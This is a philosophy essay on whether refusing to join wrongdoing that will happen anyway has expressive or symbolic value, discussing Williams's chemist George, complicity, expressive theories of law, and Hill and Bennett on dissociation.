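# The expressive and symbolic value of refusing to take part in wrongdoing

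## The charge that refusing only keeps one's hands clean

People sometimes refuse to take part in an activity because they judge it wrong, even though they know it will go on without them. Conscripts have refused to fight in wars that their refusal did nothing to shorten, and scientists have turned down weapons work that colleagues then did. People with job offers from AI companies now face the same choice. One defence is that such refusals have expressive or symbolic value. On this view, refusing shows what the person stands for and separates them from the wrong, which is worth something whatever the consequences. The usual objection, the clean-hands charge, is that a refusal that changes nothing only protects the refuser's own moral record or peace of mind.

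The standard example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work, and his poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such warfare and says he cannot accept. The older man answers that the research will continue regardless, and that the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples and would probably push the work along faster. He admits that he wants George in the job partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

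Williams meant the case as a test of consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. His co-author J. J. C. Smart defended act-utilitarianism, a version in which the relevant consequences are effects on the welfare of all human beings, or perhaps all sentient beings. On this view George should take the job, because the research would then go more slowly and his family would have an income, which is a better outcome even by the standards of someone who hates chemical weapons. It makes no difference that the rival, not George, would speed up the research if George declined. Williams called this implication negative responsibility, meaning that a consequentialist has to hold George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does.

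Williams did not think a consequentialist could give much weight to how bad George would feel about taking the job. If George feels bad because he believes he has done wrong, but taking the job has better consequences than declining it, then by the consequentialist's own standard his feeling rests on a mistake. At best it is one man's feeling. George would also not set much of an example by declining, since he is not a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. Williams still concluded that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case. He thought it absurd to ask a man to set aside convictions around which he has built his life because other people's plans have made that the option with the best consequences. This argument concerns the connection between George's convictions and his actions, and leaves open whether his refusal has any value as an expression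 of those convictions.

### Replaceability and complicity

The older chemist's argument relies on replaceability, the claim that someone else will do the work if George declines. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), also using the example of a scientist considering work on chemical weapons. He noticed that the excuse would also cover hired killers and police torturers, since somebody can always be found to do those jobs, but hardly anyone takes it seriously in those cases. Still, people who judge acts mainly by their outcomes find it hard to say what is wrong with it.

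People easily confuse replaceability with the idea that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover gave a good answer to that idea with an example. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They then develop scruples, so on the next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit does any villager a noticeable harm, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a share in a noticeable harm counts as a fraction of that harm, not as zero. This does not defend George's refusal against the objection that he is replaceable, because even if his share of the research were large, the rival would contribute as much or more.

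Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help much either. Glover adopted the philosopher David Lyons's point that the question has to describe the act properly. If every chemist took such a job only when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it, the outcome would be roughly the same as if they had all refused.

Replaceability concerns what George's choice changes. Whether he would be complicit, sharing the blame for what other people do with the weapons, is a separate question. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. People who carry out a wrong together are guilty of more than complicity, since each is a principal and bears full responsibility. Someone who pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past may be guilty of less, because the pardon contributes nothing to it. Between these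 cases, how complicit a person is depends on factors such as how close the contribution was to the wrong and whether it was reversible.

The threshold for complicity is low. On Lepora and Goodin's account, as summarised in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, an article about fertility medicine, people are complicit if they contribute voluntarily to something wrong and know, or culpably fail to know, that they are contributing and that there is something wrong with it. They need not share the wrongdoer's aims. If the weapons programme is wrong, George would be complicit in it from the day he started, however much he hated it.

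A person who takes part in wrongdoing would be complicit even if he was replaceable. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, an article on drug policy, uses the case of someone who sells a gun to a murderer. The seller is complicit even if the murderer could have bought a gun elsewhere or used a kitchen knife. In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) explains why with the example of an arms dealer. The dealer has to justify or excuse his own deals, even if the year's total arms sales would have been the same without him. He does not have to answer in the same way for the deals that another dealer would have made.

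Gardner did not think this settled what the arms dealer should do. He leaned towards the view that people should care as much about preventing wrongs by others as about avoiding their own, which might justify doing a wrong to prevent more or worse wrongs of the same kind. So George could be right to take the job even if taking it made him complicit. Pointing out that refusal avoids complicity therefore does not answer the clean-hands charge, because a critic can agree that refusing would keep George's hands cleaner and still ask why anyone else should care.

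### Three claims in one charge

In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, Thomas Hill (1991) considers people who protest against an injustice with no reasonable hope of ending it, preventing another or touching anyone's conscience. Some admire them. Others call the protest pointless, or foolish if it brings harm or risk, and suspect a "self-righteous desire to be, or appear, morally 'pure'". The charge that refusing only keeps one's hands clean similarly combines claims about futility, motive, and harm or risk.

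The futility claim is a prediction that the wrong will go ahead anyway, so it needs evidence in each case. Glover argued that even when it is true that "someone else will do it", accepting and declining may not have the same total effects, because either choice can have side effects.

The charge is that the refuser cares more about having clean hands than about the wrong or its victims. Williams argued in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1981) that this attributes a specific motive, which we can't infer from the refusal alone.

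Part of the charge is that other people suffer because of the refusal. In George's case, they are his wife and children and, if the rival is as zealous as the older chemist fears, whoever the weapons are eventually used against. This harm gives the charge most of its moral force. If nobody else suffered, a futile refusal would be at worst a waste of effort, and vanity would be a fairly small vice.

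Any of the claims can be true while the others are false. A celebrated scientist might refuse weapons work purely to be admired, and draw a dozen colleagues out of the field. Her motive is poor, but her refusal is not futile. An unknown scientist might refuse out of horror at what nerve gas does to people, achieve nothing, and bear the whole loss herself. Only the futility claim is true of her, and it is not obvious that she deserves criticism. How much others lose also depends on who the replacement is. If George's rival were no keener than George, the refusal would make no difference to the weapons' future victims, and the only loss would be his family's. Williams stipulated that George's refusal would be futile and that others would lose by it, but he left George's motive open.

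### Other reasons for refusing

George may have reasons to decline that have nothing to do with expression. He may think that working on such weapons is wrong in itself, as many people think murder and torture are. In that case he should decline whether or not doing so shows anything about him, and however eager his rival is. Glover was sceptical of this argument. He thought a list of absolute prohibitions long enough to block every use of "someone else will do it" would be enormous, and he could not see what criterion to use for including an act.

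Or George may expect his refusal to reduce the harm after all. Glover thought this argument much more promising. A scientist who turns down the job can look for more useful research, which the person who takes it probably would not have done. His refusal on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect him, whereas a disappointed applicant would only have complained about the shortage of posts. He can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

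Taking the job could also harm the scientist himself. Suppose he accepts it and plans to work as slowly as he can without losing the post. Glover doubted that people can keep up a permanent deception in one part of their lives without it spreading to the rest. He also thought that a scientist who was constantly disgusted with himself might lose the self-respect that people generally need to act morally at all.

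These considerations may not apply to everyone. Glover imagined a scientist in nearly the same position as George, with little standing in the profession, a large family to support and hardly any prospect of another job. He accepted that the side effects might not be a reason for such a person to refuse the post.

The expressive reason is different from all of these. By declining, George shows where he stands on chemical warfare and separates himself from those who prepare it. Philosophers disagree about how an act can do either of these things and why it would matter. Real refusals usually mix the expressive reason with the others, so they are poor evidence of its weight. An eminent chemist who refuses to design a nerve agent may well be right, but she might be just as right if refusing had no symbolic value.

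A better test is a case in which the other reasons are weak. Suppose the same laboratory wants to hire a bookkeeper. Keeping accounts is not wrong in itself. If she declines, the laboratory will hire someone else within a week, and no chemist will hear of it. Keeping its accounts is no more likely to corrupt her than keeping those of any other business. She would be complicit by Lepora and Goodin's definition, but only slightly, because her work is far removed from the weapons and contributes little to them. If she still has a good reason to refuse, it may well be the expressive one. If she has none, expression probably added little to the chemist's reasons for refusing either.

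### What an answer has to show

A defender of the expressive reason has to answer the charge's claims about futility, motive and what is lost by refusing directly. Futility comes first because the defence is meant for cases in which the wrong goes ahead anyway, so the reason has to hold even when refusing has no good effects. A defender can welcome the fact that refusals sometimes persuade people. But if George's refusal were valuable only because it might persuade colleagues, the expressive reason would just be the hope of reducing harm, and he would have no such reason to refuse when nobody was listening.

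The reason also has to concern something beyond the refuser. Glover and Gardner both discuss a line by the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that a simple, courageous man does not take part in the lie, and that the lie may come into the world and even dominate it, "but not through me". Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle. The last phrase mentions only the speaker, and a critic will take it as an admission that he cares only about keeping his own hands clean. The defender needs to explain what his refusal has to do with the people who suffer from the lie, or with those who tell it.

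Finally, the expressive reason to refuse must have a limit when the stakes are high. Williams paired George's case with that of Jim, who walks into a South American town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier will kill all twenty, and the captives are begging him to accept. Williams rejected the utilitarian answer for George but supposed that it was probably right for Jim. It would be very hard to accept a defence of refusal that allowed Jim to let nineteen more people die for the sake of what his refusal expressed.

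Philosophers who write about "dirty hands" in politics approach this limit by asking when a leader should do wrong to avert a disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* recounts that the American theorist Michael Walzer at first thought a leader might have to order torture to save hundreds of people, but later held that only a threat to the survival of a whole community could warrant such acts. Others, including Kant, have held that some prohibitions have no exceptions. A defender of the expressive reason can hardly rely on that position, because the reason is supposed to apply even when the work breaks no prohibition, as with the bookkeeper. If even the ban on killing the innocent has exceptions, as Walzer thought, a reason based on what an act expresses should give way at much lower stakes. Jim's case is well past that point. George's is harder to judge,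 because nobody will die this week if he declines, but his children are already suffering from his lack of a job.

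## How an action, or a refusal to act, expresses a value

George's defender says that declining the job shows where he stands on chemical warfare. But George has only said no to an older colleague, and people turn down jobs for many reasons. The most detailed account of how an act can show an attitude comes from legal theory. In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the law professor Richard Pildes defend the idea that courts may strike down a law because of the attitude it expresses, such as contempt for a racial group. They begin with individuals because they think similar principles apply to a person and to a state.

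### What expression is

Anderson and Pildes use "expression" for any way an action or statement manifests a state of mind, such as a belief, mood, intention or attitude. People can express a state of mind without words, for example with a shrug of indifference or a sneer of contempt.

On their account, expressing a state of mind makes it real. They imagine a father who never pays attention to his daughter's interests or treats them as a reason to help her. We would say that he does not love her. If he did help her out of love, the help would make that love real. On this view, George's refusal helps make his opposition to chemical warfare real, rather than merely reporting an attitude already complete inside him. If his opposition never affected anything he did, we might doubt that he had it.

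Expressing a state of mind also makes it recognisable to the person who has it, and potentially to others. Recognising it takes interpretation. A man burning a piece of paper might be lighting a stove. If the paper is his draft card, and people around him at an antiwar rally are burning theirs, we understand that he is outraged by the draft.

People can also express a state of mind well or badly. An infatuated man may court someone so clumsily that he drives her away. A chemist who turned down weapons work in a sarcastic letter about the salary would have expressed his horror of nerve gas badly.

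Anderson had made a stronger claim in an earlier book, *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She held that people can value something in a particular way only where society has norms for doing so, and that their conduct has to "express and thereby communicate" their regard for it. The philosopher Adrian Piper objected in *Making Sense of Value* (1996) that this rules out people who value something secretly or cannot find a way to show it. She described a television commercial in which a man takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and hands her a jewel box containing a pin in the shape of a clown's face. He clearly wants to show that he values her, though nobody can tell quite what the clown means. Piper also noted that Anderson wanted societies to invent new norms when the old ones did not fit what people had come to value, which implies that people can value things before the norms exist.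 This seems right. Someone who refuses a kind of work that nobody has refused before does not care any less about the wrong because her refusal may baffle everyone she knows.

By 2000 Anderson and her co-author were sharply distinguishing expression from both communication and causation. Musicians can play music that expresses sadness without feeling sad. A law that denies black people the vote expresses contempt for them, even if the legislators passed it to please white constituents and felt no contempt themselves. Conversely, excitement makes some people with narcolepsy fall asleep, but their sleep does not express excitement.

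Communication is narrower than expression. Anderson and Pildes define communicating a state of mind as expressing it with the intention that others recognise it by recognising that intention. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal a purse, though she doesn't want anyone to notice. In the same way, the bookkeeper who quietly turns down the weapons laboratory can express her opposition to its work without telling anybody why. The defender of the expressive reason needs this result, because the reason is supposed to hold even when nobody is listening. But showing that a private refusal can express something doesn't show that the expression has value, and much expression, like the shoplifter's, has none.

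### Acting for a reason

Anderson and Pildes explain which attitude an act expresses by looking at the reasons people act on. For them, an attitude toward a person is a set of dispositions to notice things about that person, to have feelings about them, and to deliberate and act accordingly. For example, a loving parent who sees her toddler poking a key into an electrical outlet feels alarm and treats the danger as an urgent reason to step in. People express an attitude through action when they act on the reasons it gives them. Anderson and Pildes therefore evaluate an action by asking whether someone with rational or morally right attitudes toward people would accept its goal as a reason to do it.

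They illustrate this with three rationales, adapted from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard:

- I will avoid visiting my mother in hospital, so as not to give her my contagious illness.
- I will avoid visiting my mother in hospital, to spare myself unpleasantness.
- I will avoid watching television, to spare myself unpleasantness.

A son may stay away from his sick mother to protect her, and may even be required to. But if he stays away for his own comfort, that is callous, because he treats his comfort as a reason for not visiting her, which a son who cared about her would not do. The fault cannot lie in the act of staying away, since the considerate son does the same, or in the goal of avoiding unpleasantness, since nobody minds if a person switches off the television for that reason.

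Judging someone's reason for an action does not settle whether he should do it. If the callous son is also contagious, he ought to stay away, though not for the reason he has. Anderson and Pildes add that a reason for an action may be acceptable only if the action has no foreseeable side effects that ought to weigh decisively against it. Anyone who defends George's refusal therefore has to consider how it affects his children.

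People should not make expression their goal. Anderson and Pildes compare their principle with the rules of grammar, which constrain how we speak but do not tell us to produce as many correct sentences as possible. A benevolent person aims at other people's good rather than at being benevolent. Caring about people includes caring about what happens to them, so nobody can express the right attitude while disregarding consequences.

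The theory therefore supports the refuser less than it first appears to. Someone who turns down a weapons job *in order to* express her opposition has the wrong goal. She needs a reason that concerns the people the weapons would hurt, and her refusal expresses concern for them because she acts on that reason.

### Two people who decline the same job

Suppose the laboratory offers the same post, on the same terms, to two chemists called Ruth and Martin. Both decline in identical one-line letters. Ruth does so because she doesn't want to help harm the people on whom the gas may one day be used, while Martin does so to make sure nobody can blame him.

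Ruth's reason passes the test fairly easily. Someone who cared about those people would count it against a job that it involved helping to hurt them. Martin's goal is harmless in itself, and people often act on it, for example when they keep receipts so nobody can accuse them of fiddling their expenses. But as a reason for declining weapons work, it resembles the callous son's, because the victims figure in it only as a possible source of reproach. Martin is not as bad as the son, since he neglects nobody by declining and may well care about the victims too. But his refusal doesn't express that care, because it wasn't his reason for refusing.

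The difference between Ruth and Martin would show in other circumstances. If the laboratory could guarantee that nobody would ever find out, Martin would lose his reason for declining, but Ruth would keep hers. If they learned that the next candidate was likely to make the gas deadlier, it need not matter to Martin. Ruth would be torn, because her concern for the victims would also give her a reason to take the job and slow the research, which is more or less what the older chemist urged on George. The test can distinguish Ruth from Martin, but it does not settle whether Ruth should refuse. A chemist who took the job for the victims' sake would also pass, provided that he really meant to slow the work and the side effects did not count decisively against taking it.

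Someone who accuses refusers of only wanting clean hands claims they are like Martin. No doubt some are. Either chemist could give the usual explanation, "I don't want to be part of this".

Anderson and Pildes also hold people accountable for the public meaning of their actions, which their own purposes do not determine. Teenagers who sound a car horn late at night express a lack of consideration for the neighbours, even if they only mean to call a friend. A visitor from another culture may express disrespect by failing to shake someone's hand, and a book reviewer may treat a novelist with contempt without realising it. But if meaning is public, Ruth and Martin seem to have expressed the same thing, since they sent the same letter in the same circumstances.

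Simon Blackburn (2001), in *Group Minds and Expressive Harm*, distinguishes two senses of "express". It can mean reveal, so that a sigh expresses misery only if the person sighing is miserable. In a looser sense, people can also express an attitude they lack by doing something that would normally indicate it, as when someone calls a thing wonderful though she detests it. Only Ruth's refusal expresses concern for the victims in the revealing sense, though Martin's may also express it in the looser one. The defender of the expressive reason needs the revealing sense, because otherwise anybody could obtain whatever value a principled refusal has by imitating one.

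### What fixes the meaning of a refusal

It is especially hard to tell what a person values from what they don't do. Most people do not work at George's laboratory, and this expresses nothing about their values. Even someone who turned down a job there may have done so because of the pay, the commute or the manager.

Blackburn explained the difficulty by distinguishing conduct that merely accords with a principle from conduct that the principle governs. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper gives a child the right change, as honesty requires, but does it out of self-interest. Any act accords with many principles, so even if a conscientious person would have declined the job, this person may have declined it for another reason.

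It is also not enough for conscience to be the best explanation. Blackburn imagined nine rival explanations, the likeliest with a one-in-five chance of being true and the other eight with a one-in-ten chance each. The best of them is still four times as likely to be false as true. Under his stricter standard, which he called Credibility, we should attribute a commitment only when there is no credible way to make sense of what was openly said or decided without it. Suppose a club excludes everyone who lives south of a river, and the only obvious difference is that people on the north side are white and people on the south side are black. If where people live has no bearing on any purpose the club might have, we can conclude that the rule is racist, even if no member ever mentioned race. Blackburn was writing about groups, but the standard works for individuals too.

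By this standard, it is easier to show that people lacked concern than that they held a principle. The teenagers could not have made so much noise if they had been considering the neighbours, so the noise shows that they weren't, whatever else they were thinking. The refuser has a harder task, since she wants to reveal a principle she holds by not doing something.

Being asked to take part helps a refusal express a value. Anderson and Pildes point out that when people expect an answer, failing to give one can amount to repudiating a relationship, and Blackburn agreed that not replying to an invitation is a slight. A chemist who has never heard of a laboratory expresses nothing by working elsewhere, but once it offers her a post, her answer concerns that laboratory and its work.

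Circumstances can rule out other explanations for a refusal. George has no job and his family needs the money, so it is hard to believe he is holding out for better pay. His poor health could still explain his refusal, unless he says more. If the bookkeeper had three other offers that week, her refusal would be nearly impossible to interpret.

Convention helps give some acts their meaning. At an antiwar rally, everyone knows why people burn draft cards, and where handshakes are the usual greeting, everyone understands a refusal to shake hands. Turning down a job has no such settled meaning.

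Stating her reasons can only partly help a refuser express her values, because professing an attitude, or claiming to have it, is different from expressing it. Anderson and Pildes imagine a judge who tells a vicious criminal that the state condemns his crime and then releases him without punishment. The public would conclude that the judge did not mean it. People would also doubt a chemist who denounced nerve gas and then went to work on it. Professing an attitude can even undermine the message. A sign on a public lavatory announcing that Jews are welcome suggests unease about their presence, and a refuser who announces her scruples at every opportunity may leave people thinking mainly about her.

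A person's stated reasons are more credible when the rest of their conduct supports them. Blackburn suggested looking for this kind of evidence when a state flies the Confederate flag over public buildings and officials say the purpose is to remember the dead. If they have rejected other memorials that nobody could mistake for a tribute to slavery, their explanation is no longer credible. Similarly, if Ruth takes a lower-paid job in a civilian laboratory a month later, it is difficult to believe that she refused for money or convenience.

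Blackburn doubted that a contested act has a single public meaning. Different groups interpret it differently, and interpretations change over time, as they have with Mark Twain's language about race. Determining how audiences interpret refusals requires evidence.

### Adler's objection

Even if it is clear what a refusal expresses, someone can still ask why that should matter morally. The legal scholar Matthew Adler raised this question about law in an article, and Anderson and Pildes replied to it in theirs, which has the same main title.

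In *Expressive theories of law* (2000), Adler asked whether people who call a law "meaningful" mean that it has meaning in the way language does, or only in the way dark clouds "mean" rain. He also asked why a law's meaning should affect whether it is right. A utilitarian who wants to satisfy people's preferences will agree that officials should say whatever has the best results. That view is not an expressive theory, because it values the words only for their effects.

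The law professor Andrew Koppelman (2001) summarises Adler's main argument in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*. Adler started from the simplest utilitarianism and refined it step by step, considering other forms of consequentialism, then duties that hold whatever the results, then specifically political principles. He never had to add what an act expresses as a consideration in its own right. On this view, an official stigma harms people only if it damages their self-respect, their social standing or their access to good things.

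By the same reasoning, if George's refusal persuaded a colleague to leave weapons research, that effect would count in its favour. But Williams stipulated that it would have no such effect, so the meaning of the refusal would add nothing to the case for it.

Anderson and Pildes replied that Adler had confused expression with communication. He had written as if expressive theories were only about linguistic messages, so that punishing a crime would condemn it in exactly the way the sentence "this crime is wrong" does. They also thought he was wrong to look for expression in a list of moral considerations. They compared this to looking for multiplication among the types of number, not finding it, and concluding that it is irrelevant to mathematics. In their theory, expression concerns *how* people take considerations such as welfare into account, and is not a further consideration itself.

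Adler replied in *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism* (2000) that none of this applied to his argument, because he had criticised only theories about linguistic meaning and had said so at the time. He distinguished four things an "expressive theory of law" might be about: the linguistic meaning of legal decisions, their nonlinguistic meaning, their cultural impact, or the attitudes they express. He called his own subject M-expression and theirs ER-expression. The shoplifter's glance is ER-expressive, since it shows her intention, but not M-expressive, since she is not telling anyone anything. He agreed with their suggestion that the two sides had not addressed the same question.

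George's refusal is mostly expressive in Anderson and Pildes's sense. The words "I cannot accept" have a linguistic meaning, but they do not mean that chemical warfare is wrong. If his answer shows that he opposes such warfare, that is because his opposition moved him to give it. Adler left open whether this kind of expression is morally relevant.

### Why expression should matter

Koppelman quotes two other legal scholars, Steven Smith and Deborah Hellman, who both complained that Anderson and Pildes explain what expression is without showing why it should matter in its own right. Anderson and Pildes do begin to answer this by arguing that people matter, so we ought to respect and care about them, and we can't do that without letting that respect and care guide how we act. George's critic could accept all of this and say that the way to care about the victims of chemical weapons is to do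 something that helps them.

Koppelman tried to supply what was missing with a story about Rex, a racist and antisemitic king who stamps the identity papers of his black and Jewish subjects in large red letters and fines them for walking in the parks. Everyone thinks Rex is an idiot. A private fund repays the fines, nobody's standing or self-esteem suffers, and the laws have no other bad effects. Koppelman still thought the laws might wrong the people they single out. He drew on Rousseau and Hegel, who thought people have a basic need for others to recognise their worth. He also retold a story about Thurgood Marshall, a black justice of the US Supreme Court. Some tourists strayed into the justices' private lift, took Marshall for the operator and asked for the first floor. They had insulted him, even though he played along and enjoyed telling the story afterwards.

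Smith suggested to Koppelman that this was only another argument about good consequences, with respect as one of the goods. Koppelman partly agreed, but answered that the wrong to Marshall was complete before any consequences followed. He did not claim to have shown that Rousseau and Hegel were right. If they were, an act can wrong someone simply through the attitude it expresses, and futility would not be a decisive objection to caring about expression. To help George, his defender would also have to show that taking the job would insult the victims. It might if he took the job without a thought for them, but it is hard to see how it would if he took it to keep a more zealous man out.

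Blackburn doubted that anyone needs a special category of expressive harm. Speed limits exist to prevent injuries, but the police can fine a driver without proving that she endangered anybody. Similarly, there may be rules against ignoring certain people's interests because ignoring them tends to cause ordinary harm, and someone who breaks such a rule does wrong even when no harm follows. A rule against helping to make chemical weapons could give George a reason to decline even though his declining saves nobody, but that reason would come from the rule rather than from what his refusal expressed.

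Alan Strudler (2001), in *The Power of Expressive Theories of Law*, defended the expressive theory against Blackburn. He imagined a judge who is deciding whether to strike down racial segregation laws but fears that acting too early will cause unrest and lead to more wrongful stigma in the long run. Strudler argued that by reasoning this way, the judge has already failed to show equal respect for the people the laws degrade, however he rules, because he is willing to trade their humiliation for benefits to others. By the same reasoning, a chemist who works out whether taking the job would reduce deaths has already expressed the wrong attitude toward the victims.

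This would directly answer the argument from replaceability, but it proves too much, because it would also imply that Jim was wrong even to consider the captain's offer. Anderson and Pildes are more convincing, since they count disregard for consequences as one way of failing to care about people. A chemist who cared about the victims would want to know what his rival was likely to do with the job.

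## Thomas Hill and others on dissociating oneself from wrongdoing

George's defender also claims that by declining the job he separates himself from the people who prepare chemical warfare. Philosophers call this dissociation, or disassociation. A person dissociates herself from a wrong, or from a wrongdoer, by an outward act that reflects real disapproval. Much of the discussion goes back to Thomas Hill's 1979 essay on symbolic protest.

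### Protest without hope

Hill wanted to understand why people disagree so sharply about protests that have no reasonable hope of doing good. He thought it was clear enough why some call them pointless. These critics judge acts, including acts of speech, by their probable consequences, and they think nobody has to take risks unless good will probably come of it. It is harder to explain why others admire the protester. They cannot say that she did any good, and they can't just praise her courage, since people also take brave risks for silly reasons.

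A protester may simply want to say no. *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes many protests as ways of registering dissent rather than attempts to change anything. Its example is the White Rose, a group that distributed anti-Nazi pamphlets in Munich. The group is a mixed case, because its pamphlets also called on Germans to resist. Even when someone does just want to say no, that desire doesn't explain why saying it is worth the risk.

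Hill answered that people can have a reason to dissociate themselves from evil even when they cannot reduce it. Bennett (2023), in *Desert and Dissociation*, attributes much the same view to Hill, Jean Harvey and Joseph Raz. On this view, protest takes the protesters out of a compromised position in which they merely acquiesce in the wrong. Admirers of the protest can therefore admire it for something other than its results. George, for example, can decide whether to go along with the research even though he cannot stop it.

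According to Zheng (2020), in *#NotAllMen and #NotMyPresident*, Hill held that dissociating oneself from an injustice requires both an attitude and an act. Someone who disapproves of an injustice but keeps the feeling to herself has not dissociated herself from it, and neither has someone whose protest is an empty gesture. If Martin, the chemist who turned down the laboratory to make sure nobody could blame him, has no objection to nerve gas, he has kept away from the laboratory without dissociating himself from its work.

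Hill also held that a symbolic protest counts as dissociation only when there is no opportunity for genuine opposition. A clerk who learns that her firm is poisoning a river, and who could give the evidence to a regulator, does not dissociate herself from the poisoning by wearing a black armband to the office. The condition rules out easy gestures as a substitute for useful action. Although Hill defended hopeless protest, he gave consequences some weight, since he thought that the chance of success affects how much praise a protester deserves.

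This condition is awkward for George. The older chemist seems to be offering him an opportunity for genuine opposition, since he could take the job and slow the research. If that would be genuine opposition, his refusal might not count as dissociation on Hill's view. George can answer that he would be opposing the research in secret while doing it in public, and that, as Glover warned, few people can keep that up. He could also oppose it from outside by campaigning, but then the campaign would do most to separate him from the laboratory, and refusing the job would mainly save him from hypocrisy.

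The same condition sometimes permits silence. An official under a murderous regime might hide fugitives in his cellar and chat pleasantly with the police. If he denounced the regime, the police would search his house and find the fugitives. His silence is part of his opposition, unlike that of someone who keeps quiet only because speaking out would do no good and might hurt his career.

Hill also didn't want people to protest constantly. He thought that proclaiming "I am not one of them!" over and over seems "self-righteous and unnecessary". The philosopher Linda Radzik, whom Zheng also quotes, pointed out that if a group has committed crimes, a member who tells a victim that he doesn't consider himself part of it probably won't calm the victim's reasonable fears.

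### What it takes to escape blame

Hill asked whether people have a reason to dissociate themselves from a wrong. Other philosophers have asked whether doing so clears them of blame, and they disagree about how much a person must do to be cleared. The question arose in the United States in the 1960s, when some commentators held white southerners collectively responsible for racial discrimination, and Americans as a whole responsible for atrocities in Vietnam. Joel Feinberg argued in 1968 that some of these people had at most a stain on their moral records, which did not make them liable to sanctions. He thought they lacked the solidarity with one another that collective liability requires.

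McGary (1986), in *Morality and Collective Liability*, replied that a looser identification with a group is enough. People in Watts, a poor district of Los Angeles, have little in common with people in Beverly Hills, but both may rally to stop another state from taking California's water. He thought that someone who identifies with a group in this way can be liable for its unjust practices without taking part in them. One such practice was blockbusting, in which an estate agent sold a house in a white neighbourhood cheaply to a black family, expecting the white neighbours to move out and let him sell their houses to black buyers at a large profit.

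On McGary's account, a person is liable for a practice if she knows or should know about it and at least one further condition holds:

- she identifies or has solidarity with the people who engage in it;
- she does not sufficiently dissociate herself from it;
- her failure to dissociate herself was not part of a reasonable strategy to prevent further or greater harm.

McGary added the clause about strategy to protect people who collaborate with a tyranny as cover while they work to destroy it. But his wording doesn't protect them, because they have not dissociated themselves and any one of the conditions is enough for liability. He presumably meant that failing to dissociate makes a person liable *unless* it is part of such a strategy.

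McGary's standard for dissociation was fairly high. Denouncing a practice in public is enough only for people who can do nothing else, and even they have to refuse any profit from it. An estate agent's partner who publicly condemns blockbusting but keeps his share of the commission has not dissociated himself from it. McGary usually expected direct action, and more of it from people with power and influence. He did not think this standard was too demanding. Abolitionists dissociated themselves from slavery while it was still legal, and he noted that nobody has to travel great distances or spend more than a modest sum.

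By turning down the salary, George refuses to profit from the weapons. But McGary was writing about people who already have a tie to the wrongdoers, and George does not belong to the laboratory. If he declines, he will be as unconnected with it as he was before the offer. The idea of separating oneself fits resigning better than turning down a job. A defender of George might say that he is tied to the laboratory as a chemist, because his profession supplies its staff and some of its respectability. But he has that tie whether or not he takes the job, and declining does little to weaken it.

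Tracy Isaacs (2011), whose view Zheng reports, set a stricter test, on which employees escape blame for their employer's unjust acts only if they do something that might lose them their jobs. Zheng explains that the more a person sacrifices by an act, the more it signifies a wish to be apart from the group. But if sacrifice matters because it is evidence of sincerity, dissociation doesn't require it. A rich employee who resigns in horror at what her firm has done may be as sincere as a poor one, though harder to believe. Other people may also bear some of the hardship. George's wife and children would bear much of it if he refused, and he can hardly take credit for their sacrifice.

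Juha Räikkä (1997) denied that symbolic protest excuses anyone. He imagined an ethnic group that sacrifices human beings because most of its members wrongly believe there are medical reasons to do so, though they could easily discover their mistake in the well-equipped libraries nearby. *Rogue Opposition*, a reply to Räikkä, recounts that he thought only genuine opposition could clear a member of blame. He did not count opposition as genuine if it comes far too late, is inefficient, or produces more harm than it prevents. According to Zheng, even genuine opposition may fail to excuse people on Räikkä's view if they do something blameworthy in the course of it, such as causing carbon emissions on the way to a conference about climate change.

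Räikkä designed the group to resemble the rich countries of the West. If its members tried to oppose the exploitation of poor countries by giving up Western living standards, nobody would take them seriously, so they have to take part in the practice to oppose it. On this view, withdrawing from a wrong can be a way of failing to oppose it, and the older chemist could have made the same argument to George.

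Räikkä also listed questions that people commonly ask when deciding whether a whole group is responsible. One is whether every member had a chance to oppose the practice that did not look completely futile. If some had none, the common view is that not everyone is responsible. Symbolic protest is therefore of very little use as an excuse, because it was not enough if opposition might have worked, and people may not have needed an excuse if nothing could have worked.

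Hill could accept this, because a person can have a reason to do something even if doing it does not clear her of blame. George has not yet worked on the weapons, so he has no blame to be cleared of. But if dissociation neither reduces the wrong nor excuses anyone, his defender still has to explain what purpose it serves.

### Bennett's theory

Zheng observes that these philosophers left the exact nature of dissociation open. Bennett has since given a more definite account in an argument about punishment and blame. Many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Kant claimed that a society about to disband should first execute every murderer in its prisons, so that blood-guilt would not cling to its members. Bennett keeps the idea that people can become implicated in a wrong by failing to respond to it properly, even after it is over. To avoid this, Bennett argues, they must dissociate themselves,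 but they need not make the wrongdoer suffer.

Bennett's main example is a man, B, who can further his career by working as a close personal aide to a powerful person. B knows that his employer is a sexual predator who exploits people with less power, and he thinks others should blame the employer for it. But B has few other options, so he takes the job, laughs at his employer's jokes and behaves as if everything were normal. He cannot help feeling tainted. Bennett thinks the feeling is reasonable, because the victims could justifiably reproach B for not taking their side.

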